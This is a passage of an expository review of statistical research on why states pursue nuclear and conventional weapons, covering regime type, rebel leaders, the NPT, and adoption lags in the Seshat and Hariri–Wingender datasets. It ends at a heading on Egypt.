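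Some models count every year of a programme, so Libya's attempt, which ran from 1970 to 2003 without producing a bomb, counts more than thirty times. A hazard model counts only the year in which a country starts and then drops the country from the data. This makes it better for studying the decision to start, but leaves very few cases.

Two datasets underlie most of this work. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to the bomb into three stages, which amount to exploring, pursuing and acquiring it. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in the codebook for *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, used two stages, having a weapons programme and possessing weapons. The datasets classify some countries differently. South Africa's programme starts in 1974 in one and 1971 in the other. A later update by Singh and Way lists Egypt and Libya as pursuing the bomb,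 while Jo and Gartzke list no programme for either. Sweden and Yugoslavia had full programmes according to Jo and Gartzke but only explored the option according to Singh and Way.

The point at which a state counts as having nuclear weapons is open to dispute. Hymans (2023), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, notes that analysts traditionally used a state's first nuclear test, but have increasingly used its accumulation of a "significant quantity" of fissile material, roughly enough for one bomb.

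Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a 2014 journal issue on nuclear weapons, observe that most of its contributors who studied the spread of the bomb used or improved these same measures. When several such studies agree, their results are not fully independent, because any mistake in the shared dates will affect them all.

### Democracies and dictatorships

Singh and Way measured democracy with the Polity index, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). They found no clear effect of democracy, or of becoming more democratic, on whether a state explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke found that democracy had a negligible effect on both pursuit and acquisition. Both pairs of researchers found evidence that security threats matter.

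Later researchers mostly agreed. Michael Horowitz, who studied how military technology spreads, found no relationship between a country's Polity score and its chance of launching a nuclear weapons programme. Matthew Kroenig, however, found that democracies were more likely to seek the bomb, and suggested that their governments give in to voters who want one.

The average effect may be weak because democracy can both discourage and encourage nuclear programmes. Open government makes it harder for scientists and officers to run a secret programme, and it gives anti-nuclear movements a chance to organise. But elections reward politicians who appeal to national pride, and the bomb has been popular in France, India and Pakistan. Each of these influences could be strong in particular countries and still roughly cancel out across the whole dataset.

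### Personalist dictators

Christopher Way, the co-author of the 2004 study, later came to think that its comparison was flawed. In *Making it Personal* (2012), he and Jessica Weeks argued that dictatorships differ too much from one another to share a category. Khrushchev's party colleagues removed him from power, for example, whereas Saddam Hussein answered to nobody.

Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks's "Making It Personal" gives two reasons why personalist dictators should want nuclear weapons more than other rulers do. First, such a dictator fears both foreign intervention and his own generals, and an army strong enough to repel an invasion may be strong enough to overthrow him. Nuclear weapons offer protection without this danger because they put new military power in the hands of scientists rather than soldiers. Second, nobody in the regime can stop him from spending heavily on weapons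 while the population goes hungry, as North Korea did in the 1990s, and he can blame foreign enemies for the sanctions that follow.

Way and Weeks measured personal rule mainly with eight questions about each regime, such as whether high office depended on the leader's favour and whether he personally controlled the security forces. Stalin and Mao count as personalist on this measure, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not. Based on Singh and Way's dates for nuclear weapons pursuit, personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 7 per cent of their years between 1946 and 2009, compared with 2.1 per cent for all other regimes. The figures were 5.4 and 2.7 per cent with Jo and Gartzke's dates.

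These raw figures could mislead if personalist regimes happen to be common in dangerous regions or in countries with more resources. Way and Weeks therefore added controls, but fewer than earlier researchers had used. Personalist dictators get into more military disputes than other leaders, so controlling for the number of disputes would hide any effect that personal rule has through them. Way and Weeks instead measured danger by the number of neighbouring states, which a dictator can hardly change. Further versions of the model added an index of material and military resources, and then income per head. The last version also left out countries with very small economies.

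The table gives their estimates for personalist regimes compared with all other regimes. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For rare events, five times the odds means nearly five times the chance.

| What the model estimates | Singh and Way dates | Jo and Gartzke dates |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of pursuing the bomb in a given year, controlling for neighbours | about 11 times | about 25 times |
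| The same, with all the controls and without very small economies | about 5 times | about 6 times |
| Risk of starting a programme in a given year, controlling for neighbours | 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| The same, with all the controls and without very small economies | 3.0 times | 3.2 times |

The last two rows, which come from hazard models, matter most here but are also the least certain. Singh and Way's dates include only 17 programme starts in this period, and Jo and Gartzke's include 15. Way and Weeks ran eight versions of the model, and the result met the usual standard in four and narrowly missed it in the other four. The standard is that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in twenty.

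The fall in the odds from 11 to 5 shows how much the estimate depends on a few countries. Way and Weeks attribute almost all of the fall to missing data rather than to the added controls. The economic figures ended around 2000, so the analysis lost later years, including Libya's last years of pursuit and North Korea's eventual success. The effect of personal rule survived when they replaced the variable for neighbours with several measures of rivalry and conflict, and when they looked only at changes within countries. It also remained strong when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. This is good evidence that no single country produced the result, though it doesn't show what would happen if two or three were dropped at once.

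These estimates do not measure whether personalist dictators succeed, because a country drops out of the data once it has the bomb. Stalin, Mao and the Kims got nuclear weapons, while Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi tried for years and failed. Way and Weeks expected such regimes to run their nuclear programmes badly, for the same reasons that they run their armies badly, and they cite research by Hymans and Alexander Montgomery on why some highly personal regimes take so long to build a weapon. When they counted years of possession along with years of pursuit, personalist regimes still stood out, but this measure does not separate trying from succeeding. The published article (Way and Weeks 2014) kept the main conclusion that personalist regimes are "substantially more likely" to pursue the bomb.

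In the standard example, the United States' rival in the 1940s was the Soviet Union, a one-party state that was also a personal dictatorship, the kind of regime most likely to seek the bomb on these figures. Way and Weeks found no clear difference between democracies and the remaining dictatorships, which include communist states under collective leadership. A Soviet Union under collective leadership, with the Americans as its main rival, might still have built the bomb, but the example can't show that it would have. The American and Soviet programmes both began before the data start in 1946, so neither decision to start is among the 17.

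### Leaders who were once rebels

In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied individual leaders rather than regimes. For 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000, they recorded whether each had taken part in an attempt to overthrow a government before coming to power. They argued that such leaders have learned how easily governments fall, so they value independence and distrust promises of protection, and that having survived large risks makes them see a nuclear programme as less risky.

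Their list of leaders who pursued the bomb has 41 names from 16 countries. Of the 41, 29 were former rebels, although former rebels account for only about 36 per cent of all the years in the data. In the full model, a former rebel had a nearly 25 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against about 4 per cent for an otherwise identical leader who had never been a rebel. These figures are for a leader who has not yet spent any years in office without a programme, which is when former rebels are most likely to start one. The actual rate of pursuit across all leaders and years was about 3 per cent.

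In *Rebel With A Bomb*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) applied the model to Ukraine in 1994. They estimated that the probability of Ukraine seeking the bomb was about 9 per cent under President Leonid Kuchma, who had never been a rebel, and would have been 38 per cent under a former rebel. These estimates assume that the effect seen across the whole world since 1945 holds for one newly independent country under heavy Western pressure.

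Fuhrmann and Horowitz define rebels very broadly, including both Nehru, who used nonviolent methods, and Charles de Gaulle, who fought an occupation in uniform. Seven of the 29 rebels on their list were consecutive French leaders between 1954 and 1959, and another seven were Yugoslav. A French prime minister who continued his predecessor's programme for a few months did not make the same kind of decision as the one who began it. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that the result holds when they exclude the French leaders, use only one observation for each leader, or count only the start of programmes. The finding is therefore more robust than the list suggests, though it rests on well under 29 separate decisions.

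The model also complicates the findings on regime type. Rebel experience still had a strong effect after controlling for personalist rule, while the estimate for personalist rule was positive but not statistically significant at the usual level. Some of the apparent effect of institutions may come from the kind of person who ends up leading them. In the full model, more democratic countries were also less likely to pursue the bomb, contrary to most earlier studies. That estimate was weaker and not statistically significant in a version with fewer controls, so democracy's apparent effect depends heavily on which controls a researcher includes.

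### What treaties and pressure add

Some of the restraint in these tables may reflect the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than indifference to the bomb. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed 13 studies of the treaty's effect in *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or get nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

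The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to measure because countries choose whether to join. Some sign because they never wanted the bomb and lose nothing by promising to do without it. Others want it but sign under pressure from allies, then find that inspections and the threat of sanctions make it too hard to break the promise. Both kinds of country look the same in the data, and a government that still wants the bomb has a strong incentive to hide its interest.

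Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this in 2016 by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then comparing members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member a 1.14 per cent chance. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, and notes that hidden differences between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse it. But researchers cannot match countries on their secret intentions, which could well differ greatly between the groups.

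Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, compared the policies that governments used between 1945 and 2012 to persuade others to give up their nuclear programmes. Lasting commitments to cooperate worked best, and coercion carried the greatest risk of speeding a programme up. This fits the work on dictators, in which fear of attack is a recurring theme. But a similar problem arises here, because governments may save their threats for the states most determined to go ahead, which would make threats look less effective than they are.

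### Bell's test

By the mid-2010s, researchers had proposed more causes of nuclear proliferation than there had been nuclear weapons programmes. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements to argue that such cooperation makes recipients more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they face threats. Other studies pointed to rivalry, wealth, alliances, trade or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) used three methods to test 31 variables that earlier studies had presented as significant.

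Extreme bounds analysis reruns a model many times with different combinations of control variables. If rivalry seems to matter only when the model includes income and leaves out trade, for example, the finding is fragile. Cross-validation fits the model to part of the data and tests how well it predicts the rest. This catches models that fit the past closely because researchers have, in effect, tailored them to it. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which splits the cases by one feature after another. It can detect combinations that an ordinary regression misses, such as a threat that matters only to countries without an ally.

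Bell found that most variables did not strongly explain the existing record, and even fewer improved predictions. Prediction is a hard test because programmes are so rare. By Singh and Way's dates, a forecast each January that no country would start a programme that year would have been wrong at most 17 times between 1946 and 2009. A model has to improve on that forecast without raising dozens of false alarms. PNNL, an American government laboratory, had so few current cases that it tested its own forecasting model on past years instead, and it acknowledged that the final versions were imperfectly calibrated.

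Solingen and Malnight replied to Bell in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?* (2023). They agreed that the statistical findings were tentative, and added that most experts already knew this, but they disagreed that the theories had therefore failed. Etel Solingen's own theory, that open economies restrain leaders from seeking the bomb, had often appeared in these models in a simplified form. The usual measure of an open economy is the ratio of trade to national income, but her theory concerns the political strength of the groups that want openness. South Korea's President Park adopted an outward-looking strategy in 1964, when his country still traded very little, so a model that used the trade ratio would have misclassified him at the time. None of Bell's 31 variables directly measured the strength of such coalitions.

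They have a point, which also applies to threats. Most models measure danger by counting borders or disputes, but governments act on how their leaders interpret the danger. However, if researchers judge for themselves whether a government's coalition was outward-looking, they may infer the answer from whether it sought nuclear weapons, as Sagan complained that scholars did with threats. Crude numbers such as the trade ratio are at least harder to adjust after the fact. Solingen and Malnight recommend combining statistics with close studies of most or all of the relevant countries, which is probably the best anyone can do with so few.

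Bell and his critics agree that a weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect, because the data may be too sparse or the measure too poor to reveal one. This caution applies equally to people who think regime type is irrelevant and to people who think it is decisive.

### How much 17 starts can show

The estimates are fragile because reclassifying a few programme starts can change them substantially. If one type of regime accounted for a quarter of all country-years and 7 of the 17 programme starts, it would start programmes at 2.1 times the rate of the others. Moving two of those starts to another category, perhaps because new documents show that the programmes began under earlier governments, would lower the ratio to 1.25. Moving two starts the other way would raise it to about 3.4. The two main datasets differ by more than enough to affect the estimates in this way.

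The 17 starts are also not independent of one another. India's programme begins in the data in 1964, the year of China's first test, and Pakistan's in 1972, after India's had begun. Argentina and Brazil, which watched each other closely, have identical dates of pursuit, 1978 to 1990. The models usually account for similarities between one country's years, but it is much harder to account for one country's decision prompting another's, which is the effect that the argument about rivals concerns. Legal conditions changed too, since most countries that considered the bomb in 1995 would have broken a treaty by pursuing it, while those that considered it in 1955 would not.

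The finding that democracy makes little difference is also imprecise. In one check, Way and Weeks compared democracies with dictatorships that were not personalist and found no significant difference. Their figures imply a 95 per cent range in which these dictatorships' odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were between about half and nearly five times those of democracies. The data are compatible with no effect or a large one, mainly because there were too few cases.

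The finding is even weaker evidence about economic systems, because neither the Polity index nor the questions on personal rule measure who owns the factories. Income per head had no significant effect in Way and Weeks's models, but it is a poor guide to economic system, since planned and market economies can both be rich or poor. In Fuhrmann and Horowitz's full model, countries that traded more seemed somewhat less likely to pursue the bomb, though the estimate just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This result mildly supports Solingen but is not evidence about capitalism as such.

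Adding a variable for central planning would not solve the problem, because with so few cases it would be hard to separate the effect of planning from that of Soviet protection. Jo and Gartzke list programmes in five communist states: the Soviet Union, China, North Korea, Yugoslavia and Romania. Poland, Hungary and East Germany also had planned economies and never ran programmes, but they were under Soviet protection, and Moscow would hardly have let them build a bomb.

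None of these studies can also estimate the effect of destructive power, because they all cover the same weapon and its power doesn't vary in the data. They can show that most countries in most years did not pursue the bomb, despite its power, and that personal rule and a leader's history probably affect which ones did. Testing whether destructive power speeds adoption requires data on many weapons, including some that are much less destructive.

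## Datasets on how weapons spread, from prehistory to drones

Unlike the nuclear studies, two large datasets cover many weapons. One tracks military technology century by century over almost ten thousand years, and the other records the year in which states adopted each of 29 weapons since 1816. The second is also better for testing whether a state's political system affects how quickly it arms, because it contains more than a thousand adoptions, while the nuclear data contain at most 17 programme starts.

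### From the Stone Age to the Industrial Revolution

In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological records on past societies. They chose 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres across, such as the Paris Basin, Upper Egypt and the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico. For each century, they identified the society that held each area, which could be a single village or an empire, and noted which of 46 military technologies it had. This gave them 373 societies. They counted only technologies that a society used on a significant scale, whether people there had invented them, copied them or received them from a conqueror.

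The 46 technologies fall into six groups: metals, projectiles, hand-held weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications. Turchin and colleagues combined them into one score for each area and century. Scores generally rose, although some areas lost technologies for a while. Areas also came to have more technologies in common. The first areas to share at least ten of the 46 with another area did so between 3000 and 2500 BCE, and more and more areas joined them over the following millennia. Over the very long run, societies with different institutions seem to have tended towards the same military technologies.

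To find out what drove the scores up, they estimated a regression, which in simplified form is:

score now = a + b × own score a century ago + c × scores of nearby areas + h × scores of areas with related languages + g₁X₁ + g₂X₂ + … + error

The Xs are possible causes, also measured a century earlier, and each g estimates how much its cause adds to the later score. The delay matters because large states usually have good weapons, which could be because size leads to better weapons or because better weapons help states conquer territory. The regression compares areas that began a century with equal scores and tests whether those under larger states had gained more by the end of it.

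Areas gained more military technology when the world's population was larger. This fits a proposal by the economist Michael Kremer and others that technology grows at a rate of k × N × T, where N is the number of people in the world, each a potential inventor, T is existing technology, and k is a constant. Areas close to the Silk Routes, the trade routes across Asia, also gained more, presumably because weapons and news of weapons travelled along them. So did areas that had iron and cavalry. Turchin and colleagues combined these into one measure because the two spread over much the same territory. They think mounted archers from the Eurasian steppe threatened the farming states to the south, which responded with better armour, crossbows and walls, and took up cavalry themselves.

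The coefficients are in standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average. An area one standard deviation higher on iron and cavalry had a weapons score about 0.05 standard deviations higher a century later. The figure was about 0.04 for world population and for related languages, and 0.03 for the Silk Routes. Areas carried most of their score over from one century to the next, so these small effects could add up over a thousand years. Farm yields had the weakest effect (0.02), which did not hold in all the checks. The whole model accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in scores, largely because each area resembled its own past. Without the terms for past scores and related languages, it still accounts for 72 per cent.

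Turchin and colleagues detected no effect from the size of a state or from what they call social sophistication, which combines governance, infrastructure, information systems and money. They had expected both to matter, since large states have more resources and well-organised ones should be quicker to use new ideas. Arabia, one of their examples, had no large states in the early centuries CE but adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300, as trade drew it closer to the Roman and Persian empires.

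The model behind this result does not test whether regime type or ownership of the workshops matters, because a republic and a monarchy with equally elaborate offices and roads would get the same score for sophistication. Its time steps are also too long to show whether a system affects the pace of adoption. A databank that recorded who held Moscow in 1900 and in 2000 would miss the Soviet Union, which lasted 69 years.

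The model cannot separate copying from conquest either. If an empire conquers an area and its garrison brings iron swords and chain mail, the area's score rises just as it would if a frightened local ruler had copied them. Only copying would mean that societies with different systems chose the same weapons, because conquest replaces one society with another. Turchin and colleagues leave this problem, and the difference between inventing a weapon and adopting it, to future research. World population is a doubtful cause for another reason. It is the same for every area in any given century and grows over the long run, so anything else that grew worldwide could produce the same result. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge this and call their causal conclusions provisional.

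### Twenty-nine weapons since 1816

In *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, Hariri and Wingender (2025) track 29 weapons in almost every independent state from 1816 to 2023. The weapons range from the flintlock musket to the armed drone and fall into seven groups: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft, combat helicopters and drones. For each weapon, they tried to find the year a state's army or police first had it in service, not counting prototypes and test samples. They used about 500 sources, including declassified government reports on foreign armies, arms makers' sales registers and newspaper articles on arms deals.

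The share of states that have a weapon usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few states adopt it early, most of the others follow in a rush, and some lag behind. Prussia, for example, accepted the first practical breech-loading rifle in 1841 and issued it to soldiers from 1848. It fired three to five times as fast as muzzle-loading rifles, and a soldier could reload it lying down. Yet only a few of Prussia's allies had copied it before Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 only a few states still lacked breech-loaders. The rifle already had these advantages in 1848, so the main change was that other governments had seen Prussia win with it.

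Hariri and Wingender compare this curve with those for artillery with a recoil mechanism, early tanks, the first jet fighters and armed drones. Unlike the rifle, the artillery, tanks and jets did not reach every state within fifty years, and drones have not been around that long. They think cost is probably one reason, since a rifle is much cheaper than a tank and some small countries have chosen to rely on allies or their remoteness instead. If destructive power decided how weapons spread, jet fighters should have spread further and faster than rifles. These few curves suggest that power can't make up for a high price, but they can't show whether it would matter among weapons of equal price.

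### Which states adopt sooner

Hariri and Wingender also measured adoption lags, the years between a weapon's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a given state. France adopted the first practical field gun with a recoil mechanism in 1898 and Germany adopted one in 1904, so the German lag was six years. To explain the lags, they estimated:

lag = country effect + weapon effect − (b₁X₁ + … + b₅X₅) + error

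Each X is 1 if the state has a characteristic and 0 if not, and b is how many years sooner states with that characteristic adopt a weapon. The weapon effect removes differences between weapons, such as price, so the estimates compare states adopting the same weapon. The country effect, which only the last version includes, removes whatever stays the same about a country, such as its location, so that version compares each country with itself at different times, for example Spain as a dictatorship and as a democracy.

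| Characteristic of the state | Years sooner, tested alone | With the other four characteristics | With country effects as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the weapon's first appearance | 4.67 | 2.80 | 2.49 |
| A neighbour adopted the weapon within those ten years | 7.01 | 3.86 | 3.20 |
| Material capabilities above the world median | 7.31 | 4.68 | 1.09 |
| Income per head above the world median | 6.31 | 4.45 | −0.34 |
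| Democracy | 4.45 | 1.28 | −0.19 |

All five figures in the first column are statistically significant, but only war and a neighbour's adoption remain so in the last column. Hariri and Wingender point out that this does not mean wealth and material strength are unimportant. Countries rarely change their rank in either, so the country effects absorb most of the difference.

The estimate for neighbours fits the security dilemma and is the closest these data come to measuring pressure from rivals. But a neighbour may be an ally. When two neighbours both adopt a gun within ten years, each counts as the other's adopting neighbour, so we can't tell from the figure which was responding to the other. The same pattern would appear if an arms salesman had visited both capitals. The estimate for war has a similar weakness, because a government that plans to attack may buy new weapons before the war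 starts.

Democracies adopted weapons 4.45 years sooner on average, but they were also richer and closer to the leading military powers of Western Europe. Controlling for the other characteristics in the model reduces the advantage to 1.28 years, which could easily be due to chance. When the model compares each country with itself over time, democracies adopt about two months later. The margin of error around that last estimate runs from about three years later to nearly three years sooner. Three years is short compared with a lag of several decades, but only four years separated the first American and Soviet atomic tests. These figures are evidence against a large effect of democracy on the adoption of conventional weapons, but they do not rule out an effect that could matter in a close race. If democracy helps to make countries rich, controlling for wealth may also hide some of democracy's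 effect.

Western Europe, Russia and the United States were the quickest adopters on average over the two centuries. Russia was in turn a tsarist empire, a communist state and a market economy under an authoritarian president, but an average over the whole period cannot show whether how quickly it adopted weapons changed with its system.

### Sellers, drones and planned economies

Few states design their own tanks or jets, so an adoption lag depends partly on whether someone was willing to sell. Hariri and Wingender cite two analyses of the arms trade on this point, by Akerman and Seim and by Comola. During the Cold War, states with different political regimes were less likely to supply each other with arms, but this difference no longer mattered afterwards. Democracies also tended to import and export more arms than autocracies. The Cold War pattern probably owes a good deal to each superpower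 arming its own allies. Regime type could still affect which weapons a government can get, even when all governments want the same ones.

Hariri and Wingender date the first armed drone to the American Predator of 1995 and leave drones out of their estimates of adoption lags because the weapon is still at an early stage of its spread. Their result for democracy therefore does not cover drones and might not hold for them. If the United States refused to sell drones to dictatorships and China supplied them instead, dictatorships would catch up with democracies without wanting drones any more than before. A researcher who looked only at deliveries would conclude that the effect of regime type had changed, when the change was in who was selling. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need to know about refused requests as well as completed sales.

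The model's five characteristics do not include whether a state had a planned or a market economy. However, Hariri and Wingender's description of each weapon names the country that introduced it, which allows a rough comparison. The list below covers the 14 weapons in their data that appeared from 1934 onwards.

| Country | Weapons it introduced first |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Metal monoplane fighter (1934), Second World War medium tank (1940), first-generation main battle tank (1948), third-generation jet fighter (1960) |
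| United States | Second-generation jet fighter (1954), second-generation main battle tank (1960), attack helicopter (1967), fourth-generation jet fighter (1972), second-generation attack helicopter (1986), armed drone (1995), fifth-generation jet fighter (2005) |
| Germany | Assault rifle (1944), jet fighter (1944, in the same year as Britain) |
| West Germany | Third-generation main battle tank (1980) |

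The Soviet Union introduced four of the eight weapons that appeared up to 1960 and none of the four that appeared between then and its collapse. A planned economy could therefore lead in tanks and aircraft. Many of the later weapons relied on better radar, fire control and navigation, so the change fits the earlier evidence that Soviet industry had the most trouble with weapons that depended on advanced electronics. The list is short, and sorting tanks and jets into generations differently could change some of the dates. It also shows only which side was first, not how soon the other followed.

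### Wars between better and worse armed states

The idea that rivals must keep up with each other assumes that a state with worse weapons will suffer for it. Hariri and Wingender tested this with 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. They counted how many of the 29 weapons each side had adopted by the year before the war, and estimated the chance that the side that started it won. A draw counted as half a win. The result was:

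chance of winning = 0.50 + 0.39 × (1 if the initiator had better weapons, 0 if it had worse ones)

Initiators with better weapons therefore won 89 per cent of their wars, and those with worse weapons won 50 per cent.

However, a government with poor weapons will usually attack only if it has some other advantage, such as more soldiers or a greater willingness to accept losses. The 50 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how well a badly armed state would do in a war it hadn't chosen. Better-armed states also tend to be larger and richer. Once Hariri and Wingender allow for each side's material capabilities and regime, the advantage of better weapons falls from 39 percentage points to 22. Democracies were about 13 points more likely to win against autocracies than states were against opponents with the same type of regime, but that result is only borderline statistically significant.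 Hariri and Wingender leave the question of cause for later work.

The effect of weapons is especially hard to separate from that of economic development. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the more developed side consistently outfought the poorer one, soldier for soldier. Developed countries tend to have both more reliable equipment and more skilled troops, so their record does not isolate the effect of weapons. Once development is taken into account, democracies seem to have fought worse than other states. Hariri and Wingender had income figures for both sides in only 67 of their wars, but in those wars better weapons still raised the chance of winning.

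Their count gives every weapon equal weight, so a new type of musket adds as much to a state's total as a new type of jet. It measures how modern an arsenal is more than how destructive it is. These figures also count the loss of a border province the same as the loss of a country. Because states rarely cease to exist after losing a war, the figures are weak evidence that competition removes badly armed states, though they do give leaders good reason to fear falling behind.

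### Weapons against a government's own people

Hariri and Wingender originally collected their data to study how governments repress their own populations. A ruler who expects an uprising has a reason to buy tanks and helicopters even if no foreign state threatens him. Two neighbours may therefore adopt the same weapon because each ruler fears an uprising rather than the other state.

To see whether such weapons work, Hariri and Wingender divided the world's autocracies into those with more advanced weapons than the median autocracy and those with less advanced ones, allowing for income and other differences. In the less well-armed autocracies, the chance of a transition to democracy was 15 percentage points higher a year after a popular movement against the regime began, and it stayed higher for several years. In the better-armed ones, the increase was small and statistically insignificant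 after a year, and close to zero after that. Since 1816, autocracies with less advanced weapons have become democracies about twice as often as the others. Most of that difference arose before the Second World War and after 1989.

These are correlations, although Hariri and Wingender argued in an earlier paper that the relationship is probably causal. In that paper, they also found that advanced weapons made every kind of regime change except military coups less likely. That exception fits Way and Weeks's point that personalist dictators have to fear their own armies.

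If weapons help decide which regimes survive, comparisons of democracies and dictatorships become harder to interpret. Poorly armed dictatorships would be more likely to become democracies, so the remaining dictatorships would be better armed on average. This could hide a real tendency for dictatorship to slow the adoption of weapons.

### Competition and civilian technology

Civilian technologies such as railways and telephones offer a way to see how competition between states affects adoption when destructive power is absent. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied twenty important technologies, most of them civilian, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured the annual growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway or tractors.

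They observe that governments often obstruct new technology to protect firms that would lose from it. A foreign threat can make this too dangerous. In their model, the pressure on a government to allow new technology is p/γ, where p is the chance of a dispute with another state and γ is how widely states differ in strength. A few more railways may decide a dispute between closely matched states, but they would rarely change the result when states differ greatly, because most possible opponents are then either far too strong to resist or too weak to matter.

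Milner and Solstad therefore expected technology to spread faster when no few states dominated the world. They measured the concentration of power with a standard index:

concentration = √[(Σs² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states and s is each state's average share of six world totals: population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, steel production and energy use. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. With four states holding 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, it is 0.6. It averaged about 0.28 in their main data. A fall of one standard deviation, to 0.24, goes with technology use growing by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26.

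Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round, which suggests that concentration affects adoption. The relationship became about 20 per cent stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which help little in a conflict with another state. Competition appears to favour technologies that make a state stronger, whether or not they are destructive.

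Their best illustration is Sweden, where parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century and private attempts had failed. Opponents warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the parliament that met that November soon decided on large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as minister of finance, compared railways to fortifications. Reports on the military value of railways had already circulated in neighbouring Denmark for two decades, but Swedish politicians acted only when the world around them seemed more dangerous. By the early 1870s almost 15 per cent of government revenue went into building railways.

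The statistical case is weaker than it looks from the number of observations, because concentration changes slowly and 188 years contain only a few large swings. The estimated effect of concentration also shrinks by about a third when Milner and Solstad add the world's average level of democracy to their model of worldwide adoption. They suggest that their theory may apply less well to technology close to crucial military systems, which dominant states can agree to withhold, as the two superpowers did when they cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology during the Cold War.

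Within countries, more democratic government went with slightly faster technology adoption, by about 0.1 percentage points a year for each point on the Polity index. A country that moved from −10 to +10 would therefore adopt technology roughly 2 percentage points faster each year, although rounding makes that figure imprecise. Hariri and Wingender found no such effect for weapons when they compared each country with itself over time. The two measures differ, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that thousands of firms and households decide whether to buy telephones or tractors, and a government can let them or stop them. An army decides centrally what to issue to its soldiers under any regime. Tsarist Russia, for example, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and had two million made within five years.

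Secrecy might still slow the spread of military technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, Schmid (2017) tested this by counting patent citations, since new patents have to cite the earlier ones they build on. He studied 17,735 inventions, 2,112 of them military, that the 35 leading filers of military patents, including Raytheon, Boeing and the US Navy, patented between 2006 and 2010. Military patents received about 3 per cent fewer citations than civilian patents of similar breadth and coverage, a difference well within the margin of error (about 11 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more). Among the military patents, those owned by government agencies received no fewer citations than those owned by firms.

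This finding concerns the flow of ideas into later inventions, not adoption by rival states. Schmid counts an idea as spread if a Boeing engineer cites a Raytheon patent, even if no foreign army ever has the device. He would miss a secret design that a spy stole for a rival, because the theft would leave no citation. The civilian patents he studied also came from organisations with large defence businesses, so he did not compare military technology with civilian technology in general. He suggests, as an idea for others to test, that military research may produce an unusual number of general-purpose technologies, such as semiconductors and the Internet, whose many uses make up for secrecy and export controls.

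### The weapons missing from the data

The main weakness of the modern weapons data is that the selection favors weapons that spread. Hariri and Wingender included improved versions of existing weapons only if they were substantially more effective and their superiority "manifested itself in widespread use". They state no such rule for entirely new kinds of weapon, such as the first tank, but they chose the list with the help of military historians, who are more likely to remember weapons that spread.

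A dataset of only widely adopted weapons can show how quickly those weapons spread and who adopted them first, but not that powerful weapons always spread. Suppose that inventors offered the world's armies 40 improved weapons over a century, and that 15 came into wide use. A dataset of those 15 would contain only successes, although armies had turned down most of the weapons they were offered. Turchin and colleagues' prehistoric data probably have a similar bias, since a weapon that one society tried and abandoned is unlikely to appear on a list of key technologies.

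Hariri and Wingender also limited their list to conventional arms, which leaves out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They omitted naval weapons because landlocked countries have no use for them, and ballistic missiles because governments rarely use them at home. These choices make sense for a study of repression, but they exclude the most destructive weapons ever built. Even among the remaining weapons, the estimates of adoption lags couldn't measure the effect of destructive power, because the weapon effect removes all differences between weapons.

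These estimates also leave out states that refuse a weapon, since a state that never adopts has no adoption lag. If half of all democracies adopted a weapon after five years and the rest never did, while every dictatorship adopted it after ten, the lags would show democracies adopting five years sooner. Hariri and Wingender did not consider this omission crucial, and they expected the country and weapon effects to reduce the resulting bias. In their map of average lags, they instead gave each non-adopter a lag of fifty years, which keeps these states in the calculation but treats a refusal as a very long delay.

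The data also cannot record a state giving up a weapon, because once a country has adopted one, the coding counts it as having that weapon or something better from then on. Hariri and Wingender say that reversals are rare and mention Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949 and kept only its police's small arms. To find out how often states turn down or abandon weapons, a researcher would need a list of every weapon that was technically feasible at a given time, regardless of what happened to it later.

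## Weapons that clashed with the social order of their adopters

The weapons datasets leave out most refusals and do not record who within a state gains or loses when the army rearms. A ruling group may understand a weapon and still dislike it because the people who will carry it are peasants or slaves. In the game set out earlier, part of the cost c then falls on the rulers, who lose rank or control. But they also bear much of the loss L, since a conqueror will probably remove them. Rulers in Egypt, Japan and Prussia all had to weigh both, under very different degrees of outside threat.

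### Guns and horsemen in Egypt

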